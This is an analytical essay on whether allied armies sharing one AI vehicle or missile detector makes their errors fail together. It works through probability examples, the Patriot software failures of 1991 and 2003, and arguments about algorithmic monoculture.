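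If an army discovers a flaw in a backbone that it shares with both its allies and its enemy, publishing a correction would protect every ally, but the enemy could install it too. Keeping the flaw secret would preserve a way to deceive the enemy's detectors but leave allied detectors open to the same attack. Telling only the allies avoids both problems as long as none of them leaks it.

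## When failing together is worse than failing separately

An enemy that hides all its launchers under the same kind of net can make two armies' detectors fail in the same week. Without such an enemy, a weakness shared by both systems may cause no joint harm for years. Joint harm depends on whether both armies encounter the triggering input at about the same time, and on how they use their detectors' reports.

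### What triggers a common weakness everywhere at once

Two allied armies in one campaign fly over the same farms, look for the same enemy equipment and work in the same weather, so a truck loaded with pipes may pass under both armies' drones on the same afternoon. Armies in different theatres would encounter such a truck at the same time only by chance. Some triggers of failure, however, do not depend on the scene and can affect every copy of a system wherever it is.

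*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives an example that involves no AI. Eight American F-22 fighters were on their first deployment to the Pacific when all their onboard computers failed as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testers had not noticed how the date line would affect the software. Every F-22 with that software presumably had the same flaw, but these eight failed at the same time because they crossed the date line together.

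In the 1991 Gulf War, running time triggered a software fault in the Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. According to *Patriot Missile Software Problem*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, the software lost a little precision when it converted the time, and the error grew the longer the system ran. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, looked in the wrong place for an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 Americans. A crew that restarted its system often would hardly have noticed the fault.

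An update can give many users the same new fault at once. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon must adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release but lacks the staff and infrastructure to evaluate them that quickly. They are mainly concerned with language models. If vehicle detectors followed the same schedule, units running different versions would all get the same new faults within about a month. Allies with their own copies, as NATO has of Maven, might install an update later, so a new fault would not reach every force at once, but a correction would also reach those allies later.

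Armies need not meet the trigger on the same day. Suppose that each army meets a pipe-laden truck once every 20 days on average, at random times, and that the first army notices its mistake at once. If a correction takes T days to reach the second army, the chance that the second army meets such a truck first is

1 − e^(−T/20)

which is 22% for a correction that takes 5 days and 78% for one that takes 30. If the error is a missed launcher that nobody notices, no correction comes, and the second army will almost certainly meet the same kind of launcher sooner or later. The coincidence premise is therefore quite plausible for allies in one campaign. For armies in different theatres it holds mainly for faults that nobody has noticed, and for triggers such as dates and updates.

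### The same number of errors, differently spread

Sharing a component does not by itself change how often each system is wrong. If detectors A and B are wrong on shares a and b of the inputs, the average number of errors per input is a + b, however much their errors overlap. With J for the joint failure rate,

share of inputs on which both are wrong = J

share of inputs on which at least one is wrong = a + b − J

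Every percentage point that sharing adds to J therefore lowers by one point the percentage of inputs on which at least one detector is wrong. Sharing thus reduces harm when a single detector's error is enough to cause it, and increases harm when both detectors must be wrong.

Two layers of air defence that each miss 10% of incoming drones make 20 misses between them for every 100 drones, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, both layers detect 81 drones, only one layer detects 18, and one drone gets through. If the errors are identical, both layers detect the same 90 drones and ten get through.

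Suppose a headquarters strikes a vehicle only if a second army's detector also reports a launcher, and each army's detector mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for launchers. If the errors are independent, both detectors make the mistake for 0.04% of civilian vehicles, or 4 in 10,000. If the errors are identical, both make it for 2%, or 200 in 10,000, the same as if the headquarters had used only its own detector.

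If each of two detectors flags 90% of launchers and 2% of civilian vehicles, an alert is 45 times as likely for a launcher as for a civilian vehicle. A second alert multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by another 45 if the detectors are independent, but leaves the odds unchanged if they always give the same result. If 10 in 10,000 vehicles are launchers and the rest are civilian, a vehicle flagged by both detectors is a launcher about 67% of the time with independent detectors and about 4% of the time with identical ones.

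But when each army fires on its own judgement, shared errors lead to attacks on fewer civilian vehicles than independent errors do. Suppose three armies patrol the same area, and each misidentifies 2% of the 10,000 civilian vehicles there as targets. If their errors are independent, 588 vehicles (1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%) are misidentified by at least one army. If their errors are identical, all three misidentify the same 200. The armies then attack 388 fewer vehicles, because the second and third misidentify only vehicles that the first has already attacked.

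The table adds what happens to real launchers, of which each force misses 10%.

| How the forces act | Outcome | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of defence | Threats that get through | 1% | 10% |
| Strike only if two forces agree | Civilian vehicles struck | 0.04% | 2% |
| | Launchers struck | 81% | 90% |
| Any of three forces may strike | Civilian vehicles struck | 5.9% | 2% |
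| | Launchers struck | 99.9% | 90% |

Sharing therefore protects both civilians and launchers when any force may fire on its own, but puts both at greater risk when two forces must agree. If each army patrols its own sector and no vehicle meets more than one detector, overlap does not change the average number of vehicles struck.

Real detectors probably fall between the table's two columns. If two detectors each have an error rate of 2% and their errors have correlation r, both err together at a rate of 0.02² + r × 0.02 × 0.98. Bugaud found correlations between vision-language models of 0.53 across families and 0.67 within them. At those correlations, two armies that require agreement would strike about 108 civilian vehicles in 10,000 if their detectors came from different families, and 135 if they came from the same one. Sharing would then add 27 vehicles, far fewer than the 196 that separate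 the table's columns, because unrelated detectors would already make many of the same mistakes. These figures only illustrate the calculation, because Bugaud's correlations come from questions about everyday pictures.

### The vehicles that every army gets wrong

Research on outcome homogenization mostly concerns people whom every system fails. Toups and colleagues illustrate why with three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two have no job, but if each rejects a different pair, everyone can find one. The first job offer matters far more to a candidate than the second.

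The order is reversed for a farmer mistaken for a rocket crew, because the first misidentification can be fatal and the second and third add little harm. Separate errors therefore endanger more civilians than shared ones when each army fires alone. They protect civilians when a strike needs every army's agreement, because one correct identification is then enough to prevent it.

The 2% would also tend to be people whose vehicles resemble launchers, such as farmers who irrigate their fields, and they would run the same risk on every trip. Toups and colleagues point out that people whom one system fails can often switch to another, for example by seeking a second doctor's opinion. Civilians cannot choose whose drone flies overhead. A family might escape a detector's blind spot by driving into the sector of an army with a different detector, but this would not help if both armies used the same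 one.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something should have equal chances of getting it. They answer that job candidates do not have equal claims, since some are better qualified. This answer does not work for civilians, who all have the same claim not to be attacked. But equalizing their chances is a weak argument for variety among detectors when each army fires alone, because spreading the risk more evenly would nearly triple the number of vehicles struck. The risk would still not be spread very evenly, since a truck full of pipes is more likely than an ordinary car to fool any detector.

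### Why variance matters in war

Suppose an enemy introduces a new type of drone, and each of ten air-defence units has a detector with a 10% chance of failing to recognise it. On average, one unit fails, whether or not the units share a detector. If the detectors fail independently, there is a 35% chance that no unit fails and about a 0.2% chance that five or more do. If all ten units share one detector, there is a 90% chance that none fails, so the shared detector would usually look better, but there is a 10% chance that all ten fail.

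The average is a poor guide here because losses don't rise in proportion to the number of units that fail. Nine working units can often cover for the tenth, but if all ten fail, the enemy can attack everything they were protecting until someone fixes the fault. Once the enemy notices the failure, it has a reason to keep attacking. A side that expects to lose with average results might accept this gamble, but an alliance that is otherwise ahead has little reason to.

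Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm an autonomous weapon could do before a person can correct it. It depends on factors such as the weapon's ammunition, range and speed, and on how long a correction takes. Because a software flaw in one weapon is probably in every identical one, Scharre argues that armed forces should count the combined damage potential of all weapons of that type in operation at once. The worst outcome would be "mass fratricide", with large numbers of weapons attacking friendly forces.

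This argument is strongest for weapons that choose their own targets. Scharre regards a person who approves each attack as a fail-safe, because they can stop the weapon after its first mistake even if they could not prevent it. That person can also limit the damage from a shared flaw if they learn that the first strike was a mistake. An officer who takes a second army's report as confirmation may be slower to look for a mistake.

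### What carries over from the defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture mainly in hiring, so we need to check whether each step of their argument holds when the decision is whether to attack.

Their reply to the worry about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs. With 100 candidates and 90 firms that each hire one person, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They concede that if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, more people are hired when the algorithms differ, but they answer that this example just assumes more jobs. A vehicle detector does use a fixed threshold, and no rule sets how many launchers it must find. A shortage of missiles can limit the number of strikes, but it doesn't require an army to carry out a particular number.

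The reply therefore fails for targeting, but that isn't always a reason against sharing. Forces with different detectors select more vehicles in total, so they find more launchers, but they also destroy more farm trucks if each fires without confirmation from the others. The critics cannot rely on Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring result either, because it assumes that a candidate hired by one firm is unavailable to the other, whereas two armies can both report the same truck.

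Hedden and Raghavan recognise that some settings have no quota, and that all film juries, for example, could give their award to the same actor. They expect competition to prevent this, because nobody would watch a second ceremony with the same winners. Allied armies have no comparable reason to disagree about a truck. A firm can also profit from hiring good people whom its rivals' shared algorithm overlooks. An army would gain from finding launchers that its allies miss, but overlooked launchers leave few traces, and replacing a detector takes longer than changing a hiring tool. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice, which also lack the structure of hiring, to future work.

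They also consider whether monoculture encourages people to game the system, since there is only one algorithm to beat. They answer that variety would not stop this, because a candidate could concentrate on one firm and get a job there. An enemy hiding a launcher must deceive every army that is looking, so variety protects better against camouflage than against gaming by job candidates. Decoys are more like the hiring case, because an inflatable launcher that deceives one army has already drawn some of its missiles.

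The objection they accept most readily is that several different algorithms bring more information to a decision than one shared algorithm that is no better than each of them. Their answer is to combine the different algorithms into one that everybody uses. When they simulated the hiring of 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm chose the best people, followed closely by separate algorithms, with a single ordinary shared one further behind.

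The same should hold for detectors. Suppose a detector's scores for launchers and for civilian vehicles follow bell curves of equal width. If it reports 90% of launchers and 2% of civilian vehicles, the averages of the two curves are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of two such detectors with unrelated errors widens the gap by a factor of √2, to about 4.7, while averaging two copies of the same detector leaves it unchanged. At a threshold that still catches 90% of launchers, the average of the two unrelated detectors' scores misidentifies only 0.03% of civilian vehicles. Requiring both detectors to report a vehicle gives a similar false-alarm rate, 0.04%, but catches only 81% of launchers.

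Two armies could therefore run one common system and still benefit from variety, if the system combined detectors that make different errors. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such combinations are always practical, because somebody has to build every component. The armies would also have to exchange scores quickly enough to use them, and most of the gain disappears if the errors are strongly correlated. Hedden and Raghavan think it implausible that separate algorithms make independent errors.

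Another objection, which they consider perhaps the most compelling, is that monoculture discourages exploration. If everyone relies on the same information and always picks the option that looks best, a good option with a few unlucky early results may never be tried again. They prove that, over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to misjudge which option is best than separate groups are. They think hiring partly avoids the problem, because firms that cannot all hire the same person must try others.

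Nothing forces armies to look further in this way. If a shared detector scores one kind of launcher low and analysts check only its alerts, the armies using it may never learn of the error, whereas one of several different detectors might flag the launcher. Hedden and Raghavan note that online platforms deliberately try out results that look less promising. Armies could do the same by having analysts check a random sample of the vehicles the detector did not report.

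### One fault to find and one repair to make

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture might make discrimination and other faults easier to find, because every outcome comes from one algorithm. This is plausible for detectors, since allies could test one system thoroughly instead of testing five less well, and warn one another about its mistakes.

Using different detectors also helps find faults, because their disagreements point to errors. If two detectors each misidentify 2% of 10,000 civilian vehicles independently, at least one of them misidentifies 396. They disagree on 392 of these, so an analyst who checks the disagreements would find nearly every mistake. Two copies of one detector would misidentify the same 200 vehicles and disagree on none. Fault-finding is therefore a reason to share a detector only if armies use the shared detector to test more or to report mistakes to one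 another.

The 1991 Gulf War shows both the value and the limits of a shared repair. American commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders could shut the systems down, but Israeli commanders used them on their own Patriots. GAO reports that two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, Israeli data showed the US Army that the system lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. The Army corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck.

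### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot's software applied programmed rules and did not learn from images, so these cases are weak evidence about neural networks. But they show how units that share a design can make the same mistake, and how their operators react.

On 22 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, lists several contributory causes, including the way the Patriot computer classified missiles. The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on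 radars, were based on the many types available worldwide and were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators had a limited view of the airspace. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they had about a minute to decide. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military release, puts more weight on the aircraft's transponder. In that account, Central Command's investigators blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the battery crew had followed the rules.

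The criteria matter most for monoculture because they were part of the software. Other batteries with the same version presumably had them too, and any of those might have mistaken the Tornado for a missile. A working transponder would have prevented the attack even with such broad criteria.

The second case, on 2 April, is closer to the confirmation example. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes it, drawing on Central Command's summary of its investigation. Near Karbala, one battery mistook an American F/A-18 fighter for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded it was under attack. The reports made the operators at all three sites "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered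 the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post reported that Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook a fighter for a faster missile. The common design may have led both batteries to the same error, or the error may have spread partly through the first battery's report to the others. Postol, an outside academic, proposes in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars in the same operating mode can create a false missile target when both track one aircraft. If so, the similarity of the radars would itself have been the trigger. His explanation is a guess and not an official finding.

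The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operators had relied on a largely automatic system suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the system faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The United States had deployed up to 40 Patriot units and four other nations had deployed a total of 22, so the possible encounters with friendly aircraft ran into the millions. An error rate of one in a million would produce two or three mistakes in 2.5 million encounters. The US Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot engagements were attacks on friendly forces, which would match two aircraft among eleven targets.

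The common design also defended against ballistic missiles, as the five nations that bought it intended. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. An alliance with several different systems might have avoided one of the mistaken attacks, but it might also have let a missile through.

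The two cases also bear on the argument that shared systems help allies work together. The British inquiry thought that a better view of the airspace would probably have helped the isolated battery recognise the Tornado as friendly. Near Karbala, the batteries were in contact through the command centre, which made the operators more certain of their mistake. A link to a different source of information, such as a radar aircraft that had followed the jet from its ship, might have corrected them. The Defense Science Board found such links between Patriot and other air-defence systems badly lacking. To work together, allies need common data formats and reliable communications, which do not require a common detector.

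Forces can also mistake each other's aircraft without any shared software. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the incident to Kuwaiti air defences, while EurAsian Times cites reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot them down. If one aircraft shot down all three, a single decision-maker repeated a mistake.

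The defence analyst Branko Ruzic argues in *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that AI would make errors like those of 2003 spread much further. Ruzic attributes the Tornado's loss to one battery's identification system, and says that today every node running the same AI model would repeat the failure. This overstates the contrast, because two batteries misidentified the F/A-18. The argument also assumes that every node sees similar inputs and uses similar settings, which may not be true of armies with different cameras, thresholds or fine-tuning.

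Ruzic's argument is more convincing about how widely a shared model can spread errors and how hard those errors are to diagnose. The Patriot's rules affected only Patriot batteries, but one vision model could be in drones and headquarters belonging to several armies. British investigators could also examine the Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad, whereas a neural network has no written criterion for a rocket launcher that an inquiry could read.

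Ruzic imagines an AI system that labels an allied convoy hostile with 92% confidence. Operators accept the label, and only a separate intelligence cell, working from delayed voice messages, stops the strike. Ruzic expects that a completed strike would lead partners to demand a halt to joint operations, and says the Tornado's loss caused friction in the coalition that took months to resolve. Sharing a detector could widen such a halt, because after one mistaken strike every army using it would have reason to switch it off until someone found the fault. An army with a different detector could keep flying.
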